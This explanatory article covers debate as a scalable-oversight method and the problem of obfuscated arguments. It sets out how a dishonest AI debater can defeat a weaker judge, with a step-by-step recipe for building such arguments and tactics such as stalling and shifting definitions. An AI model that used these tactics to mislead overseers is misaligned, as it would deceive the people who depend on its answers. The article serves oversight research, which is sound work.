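# Obfuscated arguments and the limits of debate as a way to favor truth

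## How debate is supposed to favor the truth

In AI safety research, debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that can work out more than their supervisors can. Two AI systems argue over the answer to a question, a weaker judge decides which argued better, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that telling the truth will be the winning strategy. The best-known obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long or intricate argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither debater can find efficiently.

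Debate is meant to address a problem with how developers train AI. A program can grade the answer to a numerical math problem, or code that comes with tests. A person has to rate most other work, and the rating is only as good as that person's ability to tell good work from bad. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent might compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and report the most surprising one. The finished paper could look fine even to an expert, and training would reinforce the cheating. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the AI and its overseer widens, so they plan to use AI systems as part of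 the oversight. Researchers call this general problem scalable oversight, and debate is one of the main proposals for solving it.

### The rules of the game

*AI safety via debate*, written at OpenAI by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), proposed the method. Two debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as "favor whoever said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

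Debaters train by self-play, the method the program AlphaZero used to reach superhuman strength at Go, and a single neural network can play both sides. After training, users can skip the debate and take the answer. Human time is scarce even during training, so under the proposal, a second model learns to predict the judge's verdicts and decides most of the debates.

Go also shows why an opponent might help a weak judge. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's move is good, but can let another copy of AlphaZero reply, let the two play to the end, and count the score.

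An argument in words would go similarly. In the paper's example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Bob's first statement would not have thought of the passport, and one who stopped after Alice's objection would not have known about the faster service. The exchange should end when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The debaters follow one line of disagreement to its end instead of listing everything there is to say about beaches and temperatures.

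### Why a lie should lose

All of this depends on Irving and colleagues' premise that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If this premise holds, they hope that both debaters tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only its own. They also hope that ordinary training methods can get close to such an equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) later turned the hope for truthful equilibria into a test for any set of debate rules, which requires the first debater to answer almost all questions correctly in every equilibrium.

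Debate is supposed to make lying harder because an opponent can narrow a false claim down to something the judge can check. Suppose a shop has 1,024 receipts for the year and the judge has time to read only one. Alice claims that they add up to $50,000, when the true total is $49,000. She must then state separate totals for the first 512 receipts and the last 512. The judge checks that the two figures add up to $50,000, so at least one of them must be false. Bob knows the true totals and points to a false one. Alice must split that half in the same way, and the process repeats. After ten rounds, only one receipt is left, and the judge reads it and sees that Alice stated a false amount. If Alice had told the truth throughout, the last receipt would have matched her figure whichever halves Bob picked.

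The judge in this example caught an error in a sum of more than a thousand numbers by doing ten additions and reading one receipt. Alice started with one false figure, but then had to defend a false figure at every level.

Irving and colleagues called the premise an empirical matter and ran one small experiment on it, with images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole image; one argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit it had announced in advance. They took turns revealing pixels. Given six random pixels, the judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. When the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and could win with any wrong one, the honest debater's win rate with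 six pixels dropped to 74.4%.

This experiment is decent evidence that an opponent can add information, but the setting favored honesty. A debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not misreport one, and both debaters picked their moves with a search procedure that could query the judge directly. The experiment doesn't measure how people fare with arguments in words.

### Argument trees and the judge as an oracle

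A debater's argument forms a simple tree. The claim in dispute is at the root, and the subclaims that support it are below. Those subclaims rest on further subclaims, down to leaves simple enough for the judge to check. In the formal version that Li and colleagues use, the parties also agree in advance on a rule for deciding a claim from the answers to its subclaims. The rule might require every subclaim to be true, or only most of them. A single human judgment settles each leaf.

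If every claim in such a tree splits into $q$ subclaims and the tree is $d$ levels deep, it has $q^d$ leaves. With ten subclaims per claim and six levels, that is a million leaves, too many for a judge to read. A debate follows only one path from the root to a leaf. The full reason for the answer is still the whole tree, but Irving and colleagues argue that one path is good evidence about the whole tree when strong opponents chose it.

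To prove anything about debate, researchers also need a mathematical stand-in for the judge. They use an oracle, a black box that takes a question written as a string of bits and returns 1 for yes or 0 for no:

$$\mathcal{O}: \{0,1\}^n \to \{0,1\}$$

The debaters and the judge can query this human-judgment oracle but cannot inspect how it reaches its answers. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) explain in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that, in real training, a debater's query represents the AI system predicting what a person would say. A query from the judge represents asking an actual person, so only these queries take human time.

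The black box is also part of the reason for having two debaters. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions one powerful but untrustworthy prover, and well-known theorems show that the verifier can check enormous computations this way. But those theorems fail when the computation includes calls to a black box, and human judgment is a black box because nobody has its source code. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that efficient checking becomes possible again when two provers compete.

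In its basic form the oracle never makes a mistake, which overstates how reliable human judges are. Irving and colleagues themselves worried about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion.

### Completeness and soundness

With the oracle in place, "debate favors the truth" becomes two separate requirements. Let Alice defend a claim and Bob attack it.

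- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, an honest Alice can win. Formally, the judge accepts the claim with probability at least $c$, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, an honest Bob can make Alice lose. Formally, the judge accepts the claim with probability at most $s$, whatever Alice does.

The definition in Brown-Cohen and colleagues requires $c > \tfrac{1}{2} > s$, with a fixed gap between $c$ and $s$. The gap can be small, because running the debate many times and taking the majority verdict pushes $c$ toward 1 and $s$ toward 0. Either property is trivial to get alone, since a judge who accepts everything gives perfect completeness and one who rejects everything gives perfect soundness. The debate over receipts has perfect completeness and soundness ($c = 1$ and $s = 0$), as long as Bob can add up the receipts.

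### How hard a question can debate settle?

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources a computer needs to solve them as the input grows. It mainly distinguishes polynomial growth, such as $n^3$, from exponential growth, such as $2^n$, where $n$ is the length of the input. For $n = 100$, $n^3$ is a million, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$, which is far out of reach for any computer.

Five classes of problems matter for debate:

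| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | Adding up receipts |
| NP | If the answer is yes, a short proof exists that a computer can check in polynomial time | Finding 300 people in a social network who are all friends with each other |
| MA | Like NP, but the checker may use random choices and may err with probability below 1/3 | Checking a written plan with human judgments that vary somewhat |
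| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns |
| NEXP | Like NP, but the proof may be exponentially long and the checking may take exponential time | Tiling a floor $2^n$ tiles wide and $2^n$ tiles long under given matching rules |

The example for NP comes from *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity. Checking a proposed group of 300 means looking up 44,850 pairs, which is easy. But nobody knows a method for finding the group that is significantly faster than trying all the possible groups. The P versus NP question, still open in December 2026, is whether a fast method exists.

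Each class in the table contains the ones above it. It can be very hard to prove that a class holds more problems than one above it. Quanta Magazine (2025) described the relation between P and PSPACE as one of the central questions of complexity theory. Most researchers expect PSPACE to be far larger than NP.

Irving and colleagues placed debate on this scale. They replaced the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm $H$ that reads some text and returns true or false, and asked what such a judge could decide with help. A judge who answers the question $q$ alone computes $H(q)$, which covers the problems in P. If one AI system may supply a supporting statement $x$, the answer is yes when some $x$ makes $H(q, x)$ true, and that covers NP. An opponent who replies with $y$ changes the condition to

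$$\exists x \, \forall y \; H(q, x, y)$$

In words, Alice has a statement that no reply from Bob can defeat. As far as anyone knows, this already goes beyond NP. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for all" to the front of the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover exactly the problems in PSPACE. So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the two debaters produces the right answer.

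The halving trick from the receipts helps show why. If a computation needs little memory but runs for $2^{40}$ steps (about 1.1 trillion), Alice can state what the memory holds at the midpoint and at the end. If the end state is false, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob says which. They then repeat the process on that half. After 40 rounds they are disputing a single step, which the judge can check. The same method works for counting the primes below $2^n$, except that the debaters halve a range of numbers instead of a stretch of time.

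Later work extended the reach of debate from PSPACE to NEXP by adding a rule, cross-examination, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues credit to Barnes and Christiano. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proved that any question that a polynomial-length debate can settle can also be settled by a debate in which the judge reads only on the order of $\log n$ bits. For a computation that a circuit of a million logic gates can carry out, the bound is 23 bits. If these models are even roughly right, human attention is not the main limit on debate.

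### What the result assumes about the debaters

Irving and colleagues described the link to complexity theory as an analogy and did not expect trainable systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also noted that their idealized model assumes a limited judge who never errs and two debaters with unlimited computing power.

They did worry that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob could not refute. Using the same network for both debaters largely solves that problem, but it does not remove a limit they share. In the shop, Bob could add up receipts to find which half of the 1,024 Alice had misstated. In the computation with $2^{40}$ steps, he may have to carry out half a trillion steps to find which half of the run contains the error. With $2^{300}$ steps, no physical computer could do this. As Li and colleagues point out, finding the flawed subclaim can take far more computation than writing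 the subclaims down.

A debater with unlimited computing power finds the flaw anyway, which is all the theorem requires, but a real AI system may have to guess which half contains it. If Bob guesses wrong and picks a half that Alice described correctly, the rest of the debate covers only true statements, the judge checks a correct step, and Alice wins with a false answer.

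## What an obfuscated argument is

A debater can know that a conclusion is false and still not know which step of the argument for it is wrong. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), gave this situation a name after meeting it again and again in human debates about physics. They call an argument obfuscated when four things are true of it:

- Both debaters know that the conclusion is false.
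- Only a few steps are flawed, but those few make the whole argument invalid.
- The argument is so large that a simple search through it will probably miss the flaws.
- Neither debater knows where the flaws are.

The earlier tree has ten subclaims per claim, six levels and a million leaves. If one leaf is false and Bob chooses his path down at random, he reaches that leaf in about one debate out of a million. To have an even chance of finding it, he would have to check half a million leaves, and debate would then have little advantage over writing out the whole argument and having someone read it. Bob can honestly tell the judge only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. Alice answers that each step is right, which is true of almost every step.

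Alice doesn't know which step of her own argument is false. In self-play, she and Bob are copies of the same network, so if she could identify the false step, Bob could too, and he would point to it.

Other definitions differ mainly in how hard the flaw must be to find. Shah and colleagues describe a claim with exactly one false subclaim, where neither debater knows which one it is, so the opponent can only guess. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) requires that finding the flaw be computationally intractable for both debaters. A comment under the post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* distinguishes a weaker and more common kind. If the task is to find the cheapest flight, Alice may present the best one she has found, knowing that a longer search would probably find a cheaper one. Bob can expose her by searching longer, so the judge can give one side more computing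 time and see whether the answer changes. With the strict kind, a thousand times more computing time might make almost no difference.

### A number whose factors nobody can find

Barnes and Christiano's simplest example is about prime numbers. In a small version of it, Alice claims that 8,051 is prime. By a theorem of Fermat's, dividing $2^{N-1}$ by $N$ leaves a remainder of 1 whenever $N$ is an odd prime, so Bob can test the claim without looking for factors. Dividing $2^{8050}$ by 8,051 leaves 2,274, so 8,051 is not prime. It must have smaller factors, but Bob doesn't learn from this test what they are.

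The test is fast even for enormous numbers, because a computer can compute the power by repeated squaring. A number with 617 digits takes about 2,000 squarings. A few composite numbers pass this simple version. The Miller–Rabin test, a refined version, detects those too with near certainty and never labels a prime as composite.

Alice now has to defend her claim. If 8,051 has smaller factors, at least one of them is no larger than its square root, which is just under 90. So she makes four subclaims:

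1. No number from 2 to 23 divides 8,051.
2. No number from 24 to 45 does.
3. No number from 46 to 67 does.
4. No number from 68 to 89 does.

If all four were true, 8,051 would be prime. The last one is false, because 8,051 is 83 × 97. Suppose Bob guesses and attacks the range from 24 to 45. Alice splits it into smaller ranges, Bob guesses again, and after a few rounds she is defending the statement that 37 does not divide 8,051. The judge does the division, finds that she is right, and awards her the debate.

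With a number this small, Bob could try all 88 candidates before the debate starts. Barnes and Christiano instead used RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, which has about $10^{308}$ candidates below its square root. Alice can still get down to a single candidate in about 308 rounds by splitting every range into ten, and she can place the boundaries so that each range seems equally likely to contain a factor. If Bob could reliably pick the right range each time, he would end the debate with a factor of RSA-2048. Refuting Alice is therefore as hard as factoring the number, and Bob has no workable way to do it.

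Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and people have recently set new records. In September 2026 the engineer Eric Lu published a factor of the 260-digit number RSA-260. Anyone could confirm it with one division, as Scientific American explained in *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher using Claude factored the slightly larger RSA-896 soon afterward. Ivezic still considers RSA-2048 out of reach for non-quantum computers.

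Whether an argument is obfuscated depends on what the debaters can compute. If someone found a fast way to factor, Bob could locate the flaw in Alice's argument, and it would no longer be obfuscated. In December, US agencies warned that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the guidance did not call RSA broken and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a possible stopgap. The details are secret, and the experts quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) disagree about whether RSA is affected.

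Barnes and Christiano did not expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because it is too easy to spot. Bob can argue that a fast test shows the number is composite and that a proof shows the test is reliable. He can tell the judge that checking this proof is far easier than factoring a 617-digit number. If the proof contained a mistake, Alice should be able to find it, so her failure to find one supports Bob. Bob's failure to find a factor is very weak evidence against him, since nobody else could find one either. A judge who understood this could refuse to accept any argument like Alice's.

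*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers letting Bob demonstrate this by multiplying two large primes of his own and putting the same kind of question to a fresh copy of Alice. If the copy says a range contains no factors when Bob knows that one of his primes lies in it, he has caught Alice claiming knowledge she doesn't have. This works because Bob can easily make a hard factoring problem along with its solution. The same post gives a problem for which he couldn't do this. The task is to find an input that a scrambling function, called a cryptographic hash, turns into zero when the input is combined with a given random string. Making up such a problem together with its answer is as hard as solving one.

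Barnes and Christiano thought that other obfuscated arguments would look much more like honest ones. They noted that people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

### The same trick in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a construction that works for any false statement $F$. Alice picks another statement $A$ that, as far as either debater can tell, has a 50% chance of being true. She then makes two claims:

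1. $A$
2. $A \Rightarrow F$

The arrow means "if $A$, then $F$", which in formal logic is false only when $A$ is true and $F$ is false. The two claims together prove $F$, and since $F$ is false, they can't both be true. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false. If $A$ is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true under the rule above. So exactly one claim is false, and Bob has to choose between them at random.

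Alice can defend either claim by doing something similar again. For the first, she picks a new statement $B$, which also has a 50% chance of being true whatever the truth about $A$. For the second, she picks another such statement, $C$. The tree now has four leaves:

- 1.1: $B \Rightarrow A$
- 1.2: $(B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A$
- 2.1: $C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$
- 2.2: $(C \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)) \Rightarrow (A \Rightarrow F)$

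Leaves 1.1 and 1.2 together prove $A$, and leaves 2.1 and 2.2 together prove $A \Rightarrow F$. Exactly one of the four is false, and which one it is depends on facts that neither debater knows:

| If $A$ is | and | the only false leaf is | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | $B$ is true | 1.1 | 1/4 |
| false | $B$ is false | 1.2 | 1/4 |
| true | $C$ is true | 2.1 | 1/4 |
| true | $C$ is false | 2.2 | 1/4 |

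In the first row, $A$ is false and $B$ is true, so "if $B$, then $A$" is false. Leaf 1.2 begins with that false statement, so it is true. Leaves 2.1 and 2.2 both end in $A \Rightarrow F$, which is true when $A$ is false, so they are true too.

Alice uses $B \Rightarrow A$ here, and not simply $B$, because she wants to avoid creating extra errors. If $A$ is true, then $B \Rightarrow A$ is true whatever $B$ is, and so is leaf 1.2. Splitting a true claim in this way always produces two true claims. Splitting a false claim produces one true and one false claim, with equal chances for which is which. The number of leaves doubles at each level while the number of false leaves stays at one, so after $d$ levels

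$$P(\text{a given leaf is false}) = \frac{1}{2^d}$$

The chance is 1/2 after one level, 1/4 after two and 1/8 after three. After 20 levels it is less than one in a million. In a debate that follows a single path, Alice needs only 20 statements like $A$ and $B$ to reach that level, because she splits only the claim that Bob attacks. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* notes that if each claim has $q$ subclaims instead of two, the chance is $1/q$ after one level and $1/q^2$ after two.

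The factoring example follows the same pattern. Let $F$ be "$N$ is prime", and let $A$ be "$N$ has no factor below $X$", for some $X < \sqrt{N}$. Then $A \Rightarrow F$ is the claim that $N$ has no factor between $X$ and $\sqrt{N}$.

The logical construction doesn't explain where Alice gets her statements, and this is a real restriction. The debaters must be unable to work out whether the statements are true, but the judge must be able to settle the last claim in the debate. Ranges of numbers meet both requirements because each range eventually shrinks to one division. For arguments in ordinary language, Barnes and Christiano offer a looser recipe:

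1. Start with an answer to defend, whether or not it is true.
2. Find a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure that an honest debater might plausibly say it, and that it would give real support to the answer even if it were false and everyone merely assumed it.
4. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, and repeat the process for whatever the opponent attacks.

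After many rounds, either Alice is defending something true or Bob has let many false assumptions stand. With enough false assumptions, she can easily defend a false claim.

### How other dishonest tactics differ

Bob could expose the flaw in an obfuscated argument by steering the debate down to it, if he knew where it was. With most other dishonest tactics, an opponent who knows the subject can see what is wrong, and may just need more time to explain it or a rule that holds the other side to what it has said.

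A "Gish gallop", named after the creationist Duane Gish, is a rapid series of weak claims, too many to answer in the time allowed. An opponent who knew the flaws could expose them all given enough time. In a debate that follows one path, he doesn't need the extra time, because he can pick any one of the bad claims. If Alice makes 100 claims and 60 are false, even a random pick catches her 60% of the time. If only one is false and her opponent doesn't know which, a random pick catches her 1% of the time.

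Shifting definitions are harder to counter. Alice might say that a policing policy "works", and decide later whether she meant that it reduced crime or that voters liked it. Barnes and Christiano compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone retreats from a bold claim to a modest one when challenged. Bob can see what she is doing, but extra time alone may not help him if she can keep changing her meaning. Cross-examination fixes this by letting Bob question a copy of Alice that the organizers saved when she made the statement. Since the copy doesn't know how the debate continued, it can't choose the most convenient meaning. Cross-examination doesn't solve the factoring example, where every copy of Alice can consistently answer that there are no factors in any range.

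Evasiveness means giving vague answers and steering the conversation away from weak points. Bob knows which question Alice is avoiding and, given time, can keep returning to it. But an unstructured debate lets her keep dodging. Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by making both debaters state explicit claims and objections, then continuing the debate on one claim and its objection.

With selective evidence, everything Alice says may be true, but she leaves out whatever hurts her case. Given enough time, Bob can expose this by supplying the missing facts. In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) worked out how much time he needs in a simple mathematical model.

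### Kovařík and Carey's model of stalling

In the model, the world is a list of features $w_1, w_2, \ldots$, each a number between 0 and 1. The question is the value of some function $f(w)$, also between 0 and 1, such as the probability that a bridge is safe. Both debaters see every feature. They give answers $a_1$ and $a_2$ and then take turns revealing one feature each. They never misstate a feature, because the judge could check it and punish the lie, so they can mislead only by choosing which features to reveal.

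The judge has the patience for $N$ features from each debater. The judge then computes $\hat f$, the expected value of $f$ given the revealed features, without allowing for the fact that the debaters chose them strategically. The first debater's score is

$$u_1 = |\hat f - a_2| - |\hat f - a_1|$$

The game is zero-sum, so whoever gave the answer closer to $\hat f$ wins.

Kovařík and Carey proved that the truth wins if $f$ depends on at most $N$ features, because either debater can then reveal all of them without help. Selective evidence therefore fails when the debate is long enough. With $N+1$ relevant features, though, the final answer can be 0 when the truth is 1, which is the largest possible error.

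A dishonest debater can exploit the time limit by stalling. Suppose Alice truthfully says the bridge is safe. Bob reveals that one bolt came from a recalled batch, and the judge's estimate drops to zero. Alice has to use a turn to show that someone replaced the bolt, which restores the estimate. The model represents this by multiplying $f$ by a factor $S(w_m, w_n)$, which is 0 if there is a problem ($w_m = 1$) without a fix ($w_n \neq 1$), and 1 otherwise. Both the problem and the fix are very unlikely in advance, so the factor doesn't affect the judge's estimate until Bob brings up the problem.

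If Alice needs five turns to make her case and has ten in total, six such distractions leave her one turn short. Kovařík and Carey also describe a stronger version in which Alice needs several turns to answer each distraction. But Alice knows every answer, so with enough extra turns she can deal with all of them.

They describe two other kinds of difficult question:

- **Unfair questions:** The answer is yes only if $K$ features all equal 1. When they do, the honest debater has to reveal all $K$, and the dishonest one only has to avoid helping.
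- **Unstable debates:** The answer depends on whether an odd or even number of features equal 1. The judge may stay at 50% until someone reveals the last one, or swing from one side to the other with every turn.

An honest debater can handle both types if there is time to reveal every relevant feature. Kovařík and Carey also suggest that if changing who speaks last makes a large difference to the score, the debate is probably too short to track the truth.

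The unfair question has the same logical form as many obfuscated arguments, in which every step must hold for the conclusion to follow. Suppose exactly one of a million required features is 0. In Kovařík and Carey's model, the honest debater sees which one, reveals it, and wins in one turn. If neither debater can tell which feature is 0, the dishonest debater's claim that all of them equal 1 is an obfuscated argument.

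## The human debates that exposed the problem

Barnes and Christiano came across obfuscated arguments while testing debate on people. In the second half of 2019, their team at OpenAI staged debates in which humans played every part. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, explains the reasoning with an example. A physicist paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson has little reason to get them right. Rules that made human experts honest in front of a layperson might also work for AI systems, and if no such rules exist, training AI systems to be honest will probably be hard too.

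Two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The team wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

Most of the problems came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take careful thought but little math. In one, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the solver has to say whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises when the ice melts. It stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water and then melts into that same weight of water. The team avoided questions that the debaters couldn't explain. They dropped one about slinkies because videos showed what happens but nobody on the project could find a good explanation.

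The first judges were workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and they tended to rush. The team then tried smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate, but the debates still didn't work reliably. That suggested a problem with the rules, so the team mostly debated among themselves, looked for strategies that let the dishonest side win, and changed the rules to block those strategies.

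Barnes and Christiano later went back to recruiting judges online, accepting only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. The physics condition kept the debate problems hard for the judges. In August 2020, Barnes's *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* invited outsiders to play the dishonest side against trained honest debaters. The team still expected a practiced honest debater to win.

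### Keeping the debate on the disputed point

In the early debates, participants could write whatever they liked. In one debate about an iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand the question and asked a new one. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

The team therefore imposed a structure. In each round, both debaters simultaneously support their positions with two to four claims, in no more than 250 characters, and then object to each other's claims. The next round is about one disputed claim and the objection to it. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

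This let Alice mislead in a new way, by making several true claims that together gave a false impression. Bob had to choose one claim to attack, and none of them was false. The team responded by adding a question to every round: which answer is better, given everything both sides said in this round? Bob could pick this question for the next round and explain why Alice's claims were misleading.

They also switched from asking whether claims were true to having the judge compare two answers to a question, because it isn't always clear whether a claim is true. For example, "The king of France is bald" is hard to call true or false, since France has no king.

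Someone also had to choose which claim to pursue. If a random draw decided who chose, Alice could return to the same question every time she won the draw, and the debate might never reach a claim the judge could assess. Barnes and Christiano made debaters give up a small part of their score to choose. Barnes told Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, that an honest debater who knows where the mistake is can give up points several times and recover them all by exposing it, while a dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds no mistake. But this rule helps Bob only if he knows which claim leads to the mistake.

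### Uncertain claims

An honest debater is often unsure, so the rules had to let debaters give probabilities. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and Bob says 98% while Alice says 99.99%. If the winner is whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability, Alice wins 98% of the time by exaggerating.

Barnes and Christiano replaced wins with a proper scoring rule, under which debaters get the best expected score by stating the probability they really believe. In the logarithmic version, a debater who gives a claim probability $p$ scores $\ln p$ if it is true and $\ln(1-p)$ if it is false. The difference between Alice's score and Bob's is then

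$$\ln\frac{0.9999}{0.98} \approx 0.02 \quad \text{if the claim is true}$$

$$\ln\frac{0.0001}{0.02} \approx -5.3 \quad \text{if the claim is false}$$

Across 100 such claims, Alice gains a total of about 2 points on the 98 true ones and loses a total of about 10.6 on the two false ones, so she no longer benefits from exaggerating.

Claims can also depend on each other. Bob may know that $A$ and $B$ can't both be true without knowing which is false. If he gives each a 50% chance, he seems to allow a 25% chance that both are true. The rules therefore had debaters answer each question assuming that the earlier answers in the same argument were right. Bob could then say that $A$ has a 50% chance, and that $B$ has no chance if $A$ is true.

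### Cross-examination

With only 250 characters, even honest debaters were often ambiguous, so judges couldn't simply punish ambiguity. In one iceberg debate, a debater used "the iceberg" in one place to mean the ice and the air inside it, and in another to mean only the ice.

Barnes and colleagues show how this works with a smaller example. Alice says that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. She supports this with two claims:

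1. There are three primes up to 5.
2. There are two primes between 5 and 10.

If Bob attacks the second claim, Alice says "between" includes 5, so the two primes are 5 and 7. If he then says she has counted 5 twice, she replies that "between" starts after 5.

The cross-examination rule takes away this choice by letting Bob question an earlier copy of Alice. The copy has to say what "between" means without knowing which claim Bob will attack. Bob attacks the addition if the answer includes 5, and the second claim if it doesn't, since only 7 is left. If copies give different answers when he repeats the question, he shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes none of the judge's time until Bob quotes from it.

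Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that an AI developer can do this without saving anything, just by removing messages from the text the language model sees. Human debaters needed a substitute. In one version, a debater who got an unexpected answer could take the debate back to where the unclear term first appeared and replay it from there. In another, each debater had a teammate who read the debate only up to that point and answered the question in the debater's place.

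Cross-examination also extends the class of problems that debate can decide in theory from PSPACE to NEXP. Without it, Alice can split a long computation in half only if she can write down everything in memory at the midpoint, and that record must be short enough for the judge to read. Cross-examination lets Bob ask a copy of Alice for any single detail of an argument far too long to write down.

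The floor-tiling problem, the earlier example for NEXP, shows how this helps. Alice claims that a valid tiling exists for a floor of $2^n \times 2^n$ tiles. For $n = 100$, nobody could write the tiling out, but naming one position on the floor takes only 200 bits. Bob asks one copy of Alice which tile goes in a certain position, and another copy which tile goes next to it. If no valid tiling exists, any fixed plan Alice has must contain two neighboring tiles that don't match. Bob asks about those two, and the judge compares them. If Alice has no fixed plan, her copies will contradict each other when Bob repeats a question.

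Bob has to find the mismatched pair among $2^{200}$ positions, though, and the theorem allows him unlimited computing power to do it.

Barnes and colleagues had another worry about training with this rule. Alice benefits from being unpredictable to Bob, but her copies must give matching answers, and Bob is a copy of the same model. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two, where all four players are identical and teammates lose unless they make the same move. They thought the cross-examination game had no equilibrium. If so, hopes about how debaters behave in equilibrium wouldn't apply to it.

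### What the rules could not fix

A 2019 debate had already shown a problem that none of these rules address. The question was which of two pipes squirts water farther, and Barnes played both sides. Barnes was sure that, without friction, both squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But under Bernoulli's principle, pressure at a constant height is lower where a fluid flows faster, which seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. As the honest debater, Barnes couldn't find the mistake in that argument.

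A judge might have found the perpetual motion argument simpler and more convincing. The team didn't want to rely on this, because the judge would have to weigh two large arguments in a field they don't understand, and debate is supposed to settle the matter on one small claim.

Barnes and colleagues also described a version with counting. Two debaters know how many numbers in one huge range have some property. They can count exactly in small ranges but can only estimate for the ranges in between. Alice overstates the total by 8. She splits the range in two and overstates each half by about 4, which is too little for Bob to notice with his estimates. He has to pick a half at random, and each split halves the overstatement he can expect to find. If it takes 13 splits to reach a range small enough to count exactly, the expected overstatement there is about $8/2^{13}$, so he has roughly one chance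 in a thousand of catching her.

By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano believed they could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published three examples as argument trees, about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each node is a subquestion with an honest and a dishonest answer. Anyone who accepts the dishonest answers below a node should accept the dishonest answer at that node. In one tree, answering yes to two subquestions leads to the conclusion "It speeds up."

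Each tree contains a flaw, either a conclusion that doesn't follow from the answers below it or a dishonest answer that is plainly worse than the honest one. Barnes and Christiano saw no easy way to find the flaw except to look at every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained it. A reader commented that the honest debater's probabilities in the ball example were what one would expect from someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

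They also drew parts of two honest trees for comparison. Each already had about 30 nodes with less than half of the tree filled in. The largest disagreement at any leaf was between about 100% and 96%, and a judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favor the honest side. This is because of the scoring rule. If the honest debater gives a true claim 99.9% and the dishonest one gives it 96%, the honest debater scores higher only if the judge thinks the claim is more than about 98.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano thought it was probably unreasonable to expect judges to be this confident.

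The honest iceberg tree was also weak at node 9. If the judge had examined that step, the honest debater would probably have lost, because the person who built the tree hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it. To fix it, they would have had to cover all the forces on the iceberg, including its slight buoyancy in air.

Barnes and Christiano gave up much of their hope for debate. They concluded that if the debaters can do only a polynomial amount of computation, people can trust debate only on questions in the complexity class MA, where the debaters can write out the whole argument.

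### How strong the evidence is

Researchers already knew that finding a flaw could take too much computation. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often create this situation in ordinary language, without anything like factoring. The three trees are reasonable evidence that this is possible, but weak evidence about how often it would work, because a few skilled people built them and published no figures on how often judges accepted them.

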